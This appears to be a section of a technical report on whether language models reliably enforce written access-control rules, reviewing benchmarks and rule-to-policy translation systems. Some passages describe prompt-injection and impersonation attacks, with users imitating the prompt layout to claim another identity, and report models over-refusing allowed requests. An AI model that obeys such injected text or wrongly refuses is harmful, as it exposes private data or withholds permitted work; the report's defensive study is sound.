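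With 300 requests in each of the four groups and three versions of the paragraph, the experiment needs 3,600 decisions. This costs far less than training a model, but a company would have to repeat part of the experiment after every significant edit. It could reduce the work by using Uber's shadow mode, running the new paragraph alongside the old one on employees' real questions without affecting their answers. An administrator would then review only the decisions that differed.

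## How reliably do models apply written permission rules?

Editing a role's paragraph is useful only if the model follows the paragraph. Four benchmarks published between May 2025 and July 2026 test this with fixed rules. Each gives a model some rules, a user and a request, and counts how often the model makes the wrong decision. The rules range from two short sentences to policies of more than 20,000 characters.

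### Two rules and six employee records

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) has the simplest rules. It uses an invented company with 45,233 employees, each with a salary, a department and a supervisor. Users may see all of their own data, but they may see another employee's data only if they work in HR or supervise that person.

The prompt contains these rules with examples, the record the user asks about and the records of five other employees. The model can reason first, but its visible reply must be either the requested value or a fixed refusal sentence. Seven models each answered three sets of 3,500 questions, half of which were forbidden.

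The published results combine both kinds of wrong decision, but they also give each model's success rate on allowed and forbidden questions. Because the two kinds of question were equally common, the false permit rate and the false refusal rate add up to twice the share of wrong decisions. Neither rate can be higher than the model's total failure rate on that kind of question. These two facts limit the rates to fairly narrow ranges for four of the models:

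| Model | False permits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 32–35% | 2–4% |
| GPT-4o | 35–42% | 9–16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 51–56% | 0–5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74–76% | 1–2% |

Llama 3.3 almost always found the right value, but it gave it to unauthorised users about three times in four. More than a third of GPT-4o mini's replies had the wrong format or contained invented data, so its access decisions are hard to judge.

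Supervisors are always allowed to see their staff's records, but GPT-4o answered only 59% of supervisors' questions correctly, compared with 84% of allowed questions overall. These questions require the model to match the user's name with the supervisor named in the record. In another group of questions, users imitated the layout of the prompt and claimed to be the employee they were asking about. GPT-4o handled 45% of these correctly and the DeepSeek model only 14%.

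Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary database could enforce both rules. They put the forbidden records in the prompt because real documents mix open and sensitive facts that a filter cannot always separate. They argue that a model that fails with two rules and a tidy table will probably do worse with real documents.

### Working out what a question needs

In ACCESS DENIED INC, users say which fact they want. More often, the model has to work out which data a question requires before it can apply a rule. Text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary-language questions into SQL database queries, are convenient for testing this because a program can list every table and column a query uses.

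Klisura and colleagues started with Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases with questions and correct queries. They gave every database four roles. The first can read everything, the second only some of the tables, and the third every table but only some of the columns. The fourth can read a few tables without sensitive data. A program labelled the requests by checking each correct query against each role's permissions.

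The study compared three ways of applying the policy. In the first, one model reads the policy and the question, then writes either a query or a refusal. In the second, one model writes a query without seeing the policy, and another model, the verifier, checks the query against the policy. The third uses a model fine-tuned on examples of both queries and refusals.

The table gives results for the first two methods when the prompt contains no worked examples. Each cell shows the F1 score for refusals, then the false permit rate.

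| Model that writes the query | Spider, one model | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one model | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 / 29% | 0.88 / 14% | 0.70 / 24% | 0.85 / 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 0.83 / 8% | 0.88 / 13% | 0.76 / 6% | 0.85 / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 / 42% | 0.87 / 12% | 0.63 / 17% | 0.84 / 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 / 44% | 0.87 / 16% | 0.55 / 39% | 0.82 / 13% |

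The verifier improved F1 in all eight comparisons, but it did not always make the system safer. With DeepSeek-R1 on Spider, F1 rose because the system refused fewer allowed requests, even though false permits increased from 8% to 13%.

The verifier has an easier job than a single model. The question "Who costs us the most?" doesn't mention pay, but the query that answers it has to name the salary column, so the verifier only needs to compare the names in the query with a list. Ordinary software can do this exactly, as the program that made the labels did, so a company with a text-to-SQL assistant has little reason to use a language model as the verifier. An assistant that answers from documents has no query to check, so it still has to work out what "costs us the most" refers to.

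Models also did better when they reasoned before deciding. When Klisura and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the best single-model F1 on Spider fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and the F1 of GPT-4o-mini with a verifier fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, where Mistral 7B scored 0.93 and let through 7% of forbidden requests. The same model scored 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases it had not seen in training, and let through 19% of forbidden requests.

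### What longer policies do

The policies in BIRD are lists of SQL statements that grant access to particular users. Klisura and colleagues sorted them by length into short (about 2,700 characters on average), medium (8,000) and long (22,700). All three methods got worse as the policies grew. A single GPT-4o-mini with worked examples fell from an F1 of 0.81 on short policies to 0.63 on long ones, and GPT-4o-mini with a verifier fell from 0.90 to 0.69. The fine-tuned Mistral fell from 0.77 to a reported 0.55, although the precision and recall given for long policies work out to 0.46.

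The paper also reports that the verifier's "leakage", defined as the share of forbidden requests it granted, rose from 5.5% to 33%. This contradicts its recall on long policies, which was 0.974 and means that only 2.6% of forbidden requests got through. The numbers do fit if the column actually counts allowed requests that the system refused, as a share of all requests. On this reading, the results of the single model and the verifier both imply that 36% of requests were forbidden under short policies, 38% under medium ones and 39% under long ones. The two should agree, since both methods answered the same questions. The false refusal rates in this table rely on that correction:

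| Policy length | One model: false permits | One model: false refusals | Verifier: false permits | Verifier: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8% | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| Medium | 12% | 37% | 6% | 28% |
| Long | 31% | 31% | 3% | 54% |

As policies grew longer, the verifier became stricter and eventually refused more than half of the requests it should have allowed, while the single model became more permissive and let through almost a third of forbidden requests.

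Longer policies usually belong to larger databases, so the test can't separate the difficulty caused by the amount of text from that caused by the number of similar tables. The long policies cover many users, so a company could shorten what the model reads, without changing the policy, by sending only the lines that apply to the person logged in. Klisura and colleagues did not test this.

The choice of verifier also matters. With GPT-4o-mini writing the queries for BIRD, and assuming that 38% of all requests were forbidden, the rates for four verifiers were approximately:

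| Verifier | False permits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 57% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B look at least as safe as GPT-4o-mini when judged only by false permits, but that is because they refused most requests, including most of the ones they should have allowed.

### How much newer models improve

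*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) created new roles for Spider and BIRD and added LiveSQLBench, whose tasks include changing data as well as reading it. A language model proposed the roles based on each database's layout. Software rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too lenient, and four people with database experience reviewed the rest. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed the first time. The final benchmark has 21,502 combinations of question and role.

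The paper reports violations and over-refusals as shares of all requests. Dividing violations by the share of forbidden requests, and over-refusals by the share of allowed requests, gives approximate error rates. Each cell shows the false permit rate, then the false refusal rate. The false permit rates are slightly too high because the paper also counts as violations allowed requests for which the model wrote a query that used forbidden data.

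| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% / 4% | 16% / 2% | 23% / 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% / 6% | 12% / 5% | 17% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 4% / 4% | 14% / 4% | 35% / 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 71% / 1% | 77% / 0% | 59% / 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 20% | 46% / 14% | 33% / 51% |

GPT-4o-mini was tested on both this benchmark and the earlier one. On Spider, it let through 29% of forbidden requests in the test by Klisura and colleagues and about 36% in this one, so the two tests are probably of similar difficulty. GPT-5 let through about 6% on Spider in the newer test. The older finding that models often ignore the policy in their prompt therefore no longer holds for the best models on small databases. It still holds to a lesser degree on larger ones, where GPT-5 let through about one forbidden request in six on BIRD and one in four on LiveSQLBench.

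The newest models in the four benchmarks date from 2025, so these results do not cover models released in 2026. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 suggests that newer models would do better, but it does not show how much better they would do on the larger databases, where GPT-5 had the most trouble.

The two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 differ greatly, which suggests that reasoning before answering matters at least as much as the choice of model family. But a model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Snowflake's Arctic-R1 7B, a reasoning model trained to write SQL, refused almost nothing. In one case it worked out that a request meant changing audit records, which it should have refused to do, but then wrote a query that only read them.

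Many of the violations would not expose any forbidden data. GPT-5-mini had about 194 violations in each run of 1,534 BIRD questions. In about 69 of these, it used a column the role could not read, which the database would have blocked. In the other 126 or so, it used only permitted columns to answer a question whose correct query needed forbidden ones. Those answers may be wrong, but they reveal only data the user could have read herself. Fei and colleagues say that the database should still enforce the permissions. They add that an exact check does not solve everything, because when the database rejects a query, the user gets neither an answer nor an explanation.

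They also tried hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model. The share of violations fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for four weaker models but rose from 13% to 27% for GPT-5-mini. Although GPT-5-mini guessed the names of hidden columns more often, its more common mistake was to answer from the columns that remained. An assistant behind a metadata filter could make a similar mistake. If Sara, the sales manager, asks about an engineer's pay and the salary table is missing from the prompt, the model may estimate the pay from the passages it did receive instead of telling her that it cannot answer.

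Fine-tuning mostly replaced false permits with false refusals. Training Llama3-SQLCoder 8B on examples made from Spider reduced its false permit rate on Spider from about 100% to 9%, but the model then refused about 39% of allowed requests. On BIRD the rates were 21% and 41%. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B refused about two-thirds of allowed requests on LiveSQLBench.

### Several permissions at once

Employees usually have several permissions with different conditions, such as a region, a budget limit and a rule about outside suppliers. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark that Klisura and colleagues also used, has 40 types of permission, chosen with the help of industry experts. Easy examples contain one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five. The model reads the permissions and a request, then answers "full", "partial" or "rejected". "Partial" means the request is acceptable except for a particular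 restriction, such as location.

GPT-4.1's F1, averaged over the three answers, falls from 0.77 with one permission to 0.64 with three and 0.26 with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.66 and then 0.26. Ten smaller models get between 13% and 22% of the hard examples right.

These scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time, however common each answer is, and gives an F1 of about 0.33 for each answer if they are equally common. A model that understood none of the questions would score close to that. To score 13%, a model has to disagree with the labels systematically or reply in a form that the scoring does not accept.

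Errors in the labels may partly explain these results. Mistral Small 3.1 wrote most of the requests and their expected answers, then scored highest of the ten smaller models. It could have an advantage if the labels contain its own mistakes, yet its answers to the hard questions matched the labels only 22% of the time. Experts reviewed the explanations for all 20,000 hard examples and had about 750 of them corrected. If the remaining labels are right, Mistral produced the correct answer about 96% of the time when writing the examples but only 22% of the time when answering them. Writing a question to fit an answer is easier than working out the answer, so this is possible, but the gap is very large.

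Label errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a perfect model to score about 0.26, roughly three-quarters of the labels would have to be wrong, and the experts would probably have noticed. Another possible cause is the vague boundary between "partial" and "rejected". Suppose Felix, the finance analyst, is allowed to see Germany's budgets and asks for those of Germany and France. One reader would give him the German budgets, and another would refuse the whole request because it goes beyond his permission.

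Klisura and colleagues' results support this. In their test, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on the easy examples was 0.29, compared with about 0.62 in the original test. Models in the original test chose "partial" too often, whereas GPT-4o-mini hardly ever chose it correctly in the new one (F1 of 0.03). Both groups tested the same model on the same benchmark, but the original prompt explained when partial access was appropriate. Adding a second model that checked the decision against explicit definitions raised the average F1 to 0.38 on the easy examples, and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the hard ones.

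These scores also cannot be separated into false permits and false refusals, because F1 does not show whether a model that wrongly answered "partial" should have answered "full" or "rejected". Every model's score fell as the number of permissions rose from one to five, but this could be because more permissions made the questions harder, made the labels less reliable, or both.

### Which rules are hard

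The best evidence is on how errors change with the amount of material the model has to search. In the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, GPT-5's false permit rate rises from 6% on Spider, where the average database has 22 columns, to 16% on BIRD (73 columns) and 23% on LiveSQLBench (96 columns). The policy-length results show a similar pattern, but both comparisons also change other things, such as how untidy the databases are and how complicated the questions are.

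Fei and colleagues report that violations increase with question difficulty. On BIRD, the share of requests where GPT-5 broke the rules rises from 9.4% for simple questions to 13.3% for the hardest. But harder questions use more columns, so they are also more likely to be forbidden, which makes difficulty itself a less certain cause. Gemma 3 4B never refused anything on BIRD, so its violation shares, 62% on simple questions and 82% on the hardest, are close to the shares of requests that were forbidden. Measured against those figures, GPT-5 let through about 15% of the forbidden simple questions and 16% of the hardest, so difficulty made almost no difference. It made some difference for weaker models, with DeepSeek V3.2 Coder going from about 71% to 86%.

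The same caution applies to queries that combine several tables. Fei and colleagues found that the share of violations rose with the number of tables joined, but a query that joins more tables is also more likely to include a forbidden one.

Models can misjudge a rule's scope, meaning exactly which things it covers, even when the rule is short. A supervisor's right depends on who reports to whom, and GPT-4o often failed to apply it even with the necessary record in its prompt. OrgAccess describes a model that did not treat Texas as part of the United States when applying a regional permission. Rules that limit access to particular rows of a table cause similar trouble. In a small extra test on five databases, Fei and colleagues limited roles to rows with certain values, such as one department or region. GPT-5 wrongly refused 9% of all requests, compared with 2% in the main Spider test, while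 its violations stayed at about 2%. Our company's rule that German finance staff may read only German accounts would also limit access by row.

The number of permissions probably matters too, but OrgAccess is the only one of the four benchmarks that varies it directly, and its labels are too doubtful for us to tell how much it matters.

The evidence is weakest on how models handle conflicting permissions. In both text-to-SQL benchmarks, permissions only grant access, as in the classical model, so they never conflict. OrgAccess includes combinations that may conflict, and an analysis of the models' reasoning found failures to resolve a conflict in 56% of the easy cases and 86% of the hard ones. But the easy examples contain only one permission, which has little to conflict with, so some of those failures must be other mistakes. An administrator could add a rule for conflicts, such as "deny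 overrides", to a role's description, but none of the four benchmarks tests whether a model would follow it.

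## Can a model translate written rules into policies that ordinary software enforces?

Even the best models in these benchmarks let through some forbidden requests, and rewording a question can change the decision. A company can instead use the model only when an administrator writes or changes a rule, to translate the text into a formal policy. A policy engine, ordinary software that evaluates such policies, then decides every request. This moves the risk of model error from each request to the translation.

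### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose our enlarged company has a salary table for each region, and an administrator writes: "Finance analysts may read the salary table for their region." The translator first splits the sentence into parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | A user whose role is finance analyst |
| Action | Read |
| Resource | A salary table |
| Condition | The table's region is the analyst's region |

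It then writes the parts as a rule. In Cedar, a language designed for access policies, the result could be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when {
  principal.role == "finance analyst" &&
  resource.type == "salary table" &&
  resource.region == principal.region
};
```

"Principal" means whoever makes the request. As in attribute-based access control (ABAC), the engine looks up the user's role and region and the table's labels, and permits the request if all three comparisons hold.

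"Their region" could mean the region where an analyst works or the one the analyst budgets for. Felix, the finance analyst, might work in the German office but prepare the budget for France. The rule above gives him the German table. If the administrator meant the region he budgets for, that rule causes a false permit for the German table and a false refusal for the French one every time Felix asks. The last line should then be `principal.budgetRegions.contains(resource.region)`, which gives him the French table.

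*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a musician lets band members download her new album. A rule that only checks whether the user's role is "band member" would admit members of any band. The rule is valid code, so someone has to find the mistake by comparing the rule with what the musician meant.

When a model translates an ambiguous rule, it usually picks one reading without indicating that there are others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) names this problem and discusses it for contested terms in law and other fields. One way to detect it is to translate the same rule several times and have software check whether the results mean the same thing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) did this with 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, translating each one five times. For twelve of them, the translations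 differed in meaning. After the system clarified the wording, all the translations agreed, though not necessarily on the meaning the author intended.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) looks for ambiguity before translating. It flagged between 19% and 40% of its input sentences, generated a question about each, such as who provides a name and email address, and rewrote the sentence to include the answer. A model supplies that answer, but for "their region" it would be better to ask the administrator.

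### Languages for the result

Policies written in such languages are often called "policy as code", because a company can store, test and review them like software. The four languages in these studies represent rules differently:

| Language | How it represents a rule |
|---|---|
| Rego, used by the engine Open Policy Agent | Logical rules over the data sent with each request |
| Cedar | Permit and forbid rules over users, actions and resources, with a schema that declares their attributes |
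| OpenFGA | Relations between users and objects |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a NIST standard | A graph that connects groups of users to groups of resources |

Cedar always uses "deny overrides", so later permissions cannot cancel a prohibition.

### Tests that share the translator's mistakes

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates sentences into the policy language Rego. A model first decides whether a sentence states an access rule, replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to and separates combined rules. It then extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. Ordinary software compares these with a list of the values the organisation recognises (the schema) and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. Finally, the model writes the Rego code, and other programs compile it and check it for common mistakes.

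In a test on 485 statements from ACRE, a public collection of access rules, the system accepted 389 and produced working code for 371. For each policy, it also generated test requests that the policy should permit and others that it should refuse. The policies passed 82.2% of the tests for permitted requests and 98.9% of those for refused ones. Taken at face value, these results mean a false refusal rate of about 18% and a false permit rate of about 1%.

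Neither figure is reliable. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures on the test generator, which had trouble with complicated rules. When a fixed program generated the tests instead of a model, only 62.1% of policies passed the first kind. The low false permit rate may be an underestimate, because the system generates the tests and the code from the same extracted parts. If the model overlooks "for their region", the condition will be missing from both the policy and its tests, and the policy will pass.

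Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, compared a single prompt asking a model for Rego with a version of this pipeline that used the same model and added extra checks. They used 372 ACRE statements in which annotators had identified a subject, an action and a resource.

| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted | 77 | 206 |
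| Policies that passed every check | 57 | 187 |
| Share of all 372 statements | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Share of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the difference in overall success comes from the number of statements attempted. The pipeline rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the annotators had found all three in each. Somebody would have to write these rules by hand, and until then the engine would refuse requests that depend on them.

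The study lists four mistakes that a compiler does not catch:

- The policy omits a prohibition and relies on refusing by default. This does no harm until another rule grants the same access.
- It drops a condition, such as "for their team".
- It replaces a particular person with a role, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- It has no default decision, and some applications treat the missing answer as permission.

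All four can cause false permits. To catch some of them, the pipeline searches the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" and sends the code back to the model if it does not compare the user with the resource's owner. The pipeline included the ownership condition in all five relevant policies, while the single prompt included it in two. The pipeline also wrote an explicit rule for seven of eight prohibitions, compared with three for the single prompt. These samples are very small, and the phrase search does not yet cover conditions such as "during business hours".

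The pipeline also adjusts its own tests. If a rule checks a field that the test request leaves out, software adds the value the rule needs, so a rule with an invented condition could still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that "correct" in their results means a rule passed the checks, not that it necessarily captures the statement's full meaning.

### Translating the rule back into English

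A better check compares the rule with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that does this, called NGAC-IR. Its model fills in a fixed template for each sentence and never writes policy code. The template records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Software restricts the model's output to the template during generation, so the model cannot, for example, put a document where a user belongs.

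A compiler that uses no language model then builds the NGAC graph. "Doctors may read patient records" becomes a node for doctors, a node for patient records and a connection labelled "read". Each connection includes a reference to its source sentence, so an auditor can see where a permission came from.

In the back-translation check, software turns each rule back into a plain English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original sentence states that rule. If our salary rule had lost its condition, the new sentence would say that finance analysts may read the salary table, with no mention of a region. A person reviews the rules that the check flags.

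The test set had 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. NGAC-IR translated 95.7% of them faithfully and got 31 wrong. The back-translation check, together with a few fixed tests, flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, five wrong translations would remain, or 0.7% of the test set. Three of those five left out a condition, the mistake that would matter most for our salary rule.

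The 95.7% somewhat overstates the quality of the translations, because it includes 133 sentences with "minor problems", such as a resource name that is too general. Such a name can expose a whole record when the rule was meant to cover one field. Only 77.0% of translations had no problems. Habib and colleagues marked the results themselves with help from a language model, though without seeing which system had produced each one.

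NIST's Policy Machine, the engine that evaluates NGAC graphs, cannot check the conditions in these rules, so a student who may register until a deadline could still register afterwards. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions in the ordinary export gave more access than the text allowed. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, which the application must then check separately. With both exports, the engine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, which confirms that it enforces the graph it receives.

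These error counts cover sentences, not requests, so they cannot be converted into false permit and false refusal rates. A mistake in a rule about the staff handbook might affect every employee, while one in a rule about an obsolete form might affect nobody.

### When correct rules combine badly

A translated policy can also be wrong when each sentence of the written rule looks simple. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a rule that lets finance managers pay invoices only in business hours and only after approval, but waives the approval when the manager is using the company's own network. A translator might write the network exception as a separate permission. That permission would waive the approval, as intended, but would also let managers on the network pay invoices outside business hours.

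Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 descriptions of this kind and one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of them and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 33.6% and 30.7% of their policies, respectively, met every requirement. Fine-tuning a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on verified policies raised its share of fully correct policies to 42.9%, and further training guided by the verification software's feedback on failed attempts raised it to 46.9%. Some of that gain may come from learning the dataset's conventions, since the training and test descriptions used the same 44 templates. A company should check a model's first draft before deploying it, because the newest models got about two-thirds of these policies wrong.

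The verification in that study uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check every possible request, whereas testing checks only a sample. AutoCedar uses the same method to correct a policy before anyone deploys it. It first builds two kinds of limit from the text. A floor is the set of requests the policy must permit, and a ceiling is the most it may permit. For our salary tables, the floor could require that analysts can read their own region's table, and the ceiling could allow only those analysts and HR partners to read it. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the short statements from which the software calculates these limits. The model then writes the policy. Whenever the solver finds a request for which the policy breaks a limit, it returns that request to the model as an example to fix.

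AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model translated the text directly. In a separate test with 316 access requests, AutoCedar's schema could express 270, and its policy decided 268 of those correctly. Direct translation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. The schema is still a weakness, because the engine cannot decide a request that the schema cannot express. The solver also cannot check whether the approved limits match what the company wanted.

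### When no document contains the whole policy

Many organisations never wrote their access rules down in one place, so *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates policies from a software project's code, comments and documentation. In one example, publishers may view their own books, according to a bookshop's documentation. The code defines "own", and a comment adds an exception that lets a publisher called Dante view a particular book belonging to someone else. A translator that read only the documentation would miss this exception.

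Reparo gives this evidence to a model, which writes a policy. Reparo then uses each language's error messages to repair the policy. A model from a different company uses the same evidence to write test requests with the expected decisions. Mostofa and colleagues applied this method to 228 public projects and checked a sample of 390 tests by hand.

| | OpenFGA | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 75 | 53 | 100 |
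| Valid after repair | 100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Decisions that matched the tests | 98–100% | 82–87% | 76–80% |
| Sampled tests that were correct | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Tests that involved six or more conditions | Under 3% | 36.6% | 35.8% |

Wrong tests probably explain some of the mismatches in Cedar and Rego, but not all, because mismatches are about twice as common as wrong tests. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to the number of conditions in each decision. They do not separate false permits from false refusals. Using different models for the policy and the tests makes shared mistakes less likely, but both can still misread a comment in the same way.

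In a smaller test on 12 Cedar projects, the policies matched 91.9% of tests when the model saw all the evidence, but 57.9% when it saw only the documentation. A company that translates its written policy may likewise miss rules that exist only in its software or in employees' habits.

The existing policies were not a reliable standard either. Between 41% and 56% of them, depending on the language, failed validation, although at least one project needed only a missing configuration file to pass. In another project, a valid policy let one named user view an album, while Reparo's policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues call this a useful generalisation. They may be right, since the album's name suggests that its photos were public, but under the original policy, access for each additional user is a false permit. The album's owner should decide whether to allow it.

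### Requests to the help desk

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate employees' requests for access to services on a network. In its example, someone who wants to use another laboratory's robot arm writes, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm." The model looks up the user and the robot arm's control service in a list of the organisation's users, devices and services, then writes a short structured change that would let the user reach the service. A fixed algorithm, rather than the model, works out the necessary policy update, and the people responsible for each of the two laboratories must approve it.

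Their benchmark, NLACBench, has 450 requests based on 50 situations in an invented university. Each situation appears with three levels of vagueness and in three writing styles. An answer counts as correct only if the whole structured change matches the expected one. With a list of 252 users, devices, services and other entries, four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Request includes all details | Request needs context | Request only implies the change | Overall |
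|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 27.3% | 9.3% | 36.4% |

The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell below 20% when the list grew to more than 2,000 entries. Searching the list by embedding and giving the model only the relevant entries raised accuracy back above 80%, and the best result with this method was 98.7%.

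The errors that remain may be hard for a reviewer to see. One request implied that a technician should have access to a server only from his own PC. GPT-4.1 usually identified the right person and server, but in 60 of 100 attempts it left out the restriction to the PC. The person approving the change would see a plausible request from a colleague and no sign that a condition was missing. Displaying the employee's original message beside the proposed change would help.

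Wessner and colleagues did not measure how well people review these changes. The benchmark also contains no malicious or unreasonable requests, so it tests whether the model understands what someone wants, not whether they should have it. The owners still decide that, and they know more about their own laboratory than a central help desk does.

### What the company gains

Once the company has approved a policy, the software makes the same decision on identical requests. An administrator doesn't need a model to list everyone who may read the French salary table, and she can trace each permission to a sentence in the written rules if the translator recorded the source. She can also reject a bad rule before it affects anyone, whereas a model that interprets role descriptions at run time makes mistakes while answering employees' questions.

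Edits are also easier to check in Cedar. Suppose the administrator removes salary access from finance analysts. With a role description, she would need to test many questions to find out whether the edit also affected Helen, the HR partner. Cedar's solver can check whether the new policy refuses any request from an HR partner that the old one permitted, and it returns either a proof that there is no such request or an example of one.

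She should keep the approved code and translate again only when the text changes, since Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different code. AutoCedar records which approved statements came from which sentence, so a reviewer only needs to recheck the parts an edit affects.

If a model mistranslates the rule for "their region", the software will apply the mistake to every request from every analyst until somebody corrects it. A company should therefore test new rules on real requests without enforcing them, as Uber does with its written boundaries.

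### Rules about meaning

Suppose the administrator adds the rule "Finance analysts may not see anything that hints at a reorganisation." The subject and the action are easy to translate, but the resource is not. The company's documents have labels for type, region and owner, but no label for whether they hint at a reorganisation. A schema check would find that the label is missing, which is better than letting the model invent one unnoticed.

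AutoCedar would propose adding the label to the schema. A reviewer might approve `resource.hintsAtReorganisation`, and the solver could then prove that the policy never shows a finance analyst a document with this label. The proof would be of little use until somebody had labelled the company's million documents. A classifier could label them, but it would make errors. The company would also have to decide how to treat unlabelled documents. Treating them as safe causes false permits, and treating them as hints could block most of Felix's work.

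Even perfect labels would not cover every case. Felix may read the salary table, which shows that twelve people share a leaving date. If the assistant pointed this out, it would hint at the reorganisation. The engine can stop finance analysts from reading the reorganisation memo, but stopping the assistant from mentioning the shared date requires a model to check the finished answer and interpret the rule again.

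## What security is lost when a role is text that a model interprets?

A rule against hints of a reorganisation needs a model to interpret it for each answer, and so does any role written as a paragraph. Conventional access control follows principles that are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight of them in 1975, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) still calls their list the canonical reference. Three of them matter most here:

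- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless something explicitly grants it.
- Least privilege: every user and program has only the rights its task requires.

The component that makes these checks is called a reference monitor. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, credit the idea to Anderson and list three requirements: the system must always invoke the monitor, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

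| Requirement | Metadata filter | Natural-language role, as in ARBITER |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Checks the label of every passage it releases | Checks the question and the answer, but no individual passage |
| Fail-safe defaults | Releases nothing without a matching role | May permit a question that no role clearly covers |
| Least privilege | The model receives only what the user may read | The model may receive anything the search finds |
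| Tamper-proof | The user's words do not affect the comparison | The user's words are part of what the model interprets |
| Verifiable | Compares two short lists | Depends on billions of weights |

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal as the default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually causes a refusal, and the person refused complains. If it grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse, a mistake lets somebody in and may go unnoticed. ARBITER's input filter leans toward granting access. It assigns general questions to every relevant role and ambiguous questions to the most likely role, and the model can answer only yes or no. A company could also let the model answer "unsure" and have ordinary software treat that as a refusal.

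The last two rows of the table have the same cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) divides a system into an untrusted part and a trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It puts the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted base and the language model outside it. A natural-language role moves the model into the trusted base. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended inspecting the software in that base line by line, but nobody can usefully do that with 14 billion weights.

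### Rules and untrusted text in one prompt

ARBITER's input filter receives the role descriptions, the worked examples, the user's role and the user's message as one text. The model has to work out which parts are rules and which part is the message to judge. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to mistake text in a message or document for an instruction.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this fix does not work for language models, because they only predict the next fragment of text and have no separate channel for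 instructions. He therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

A user can inject text into a role check through her own question, which the input filter reads. An outsider can inject text through a document, where it may influence the answer and, through the answer, the output filter. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes that a model write an agent's permissions from a description of its task, and lists the same danger, that the description could manipulate the model into granting too much access. The model might also confidently approve a dangerous policy without any attack.

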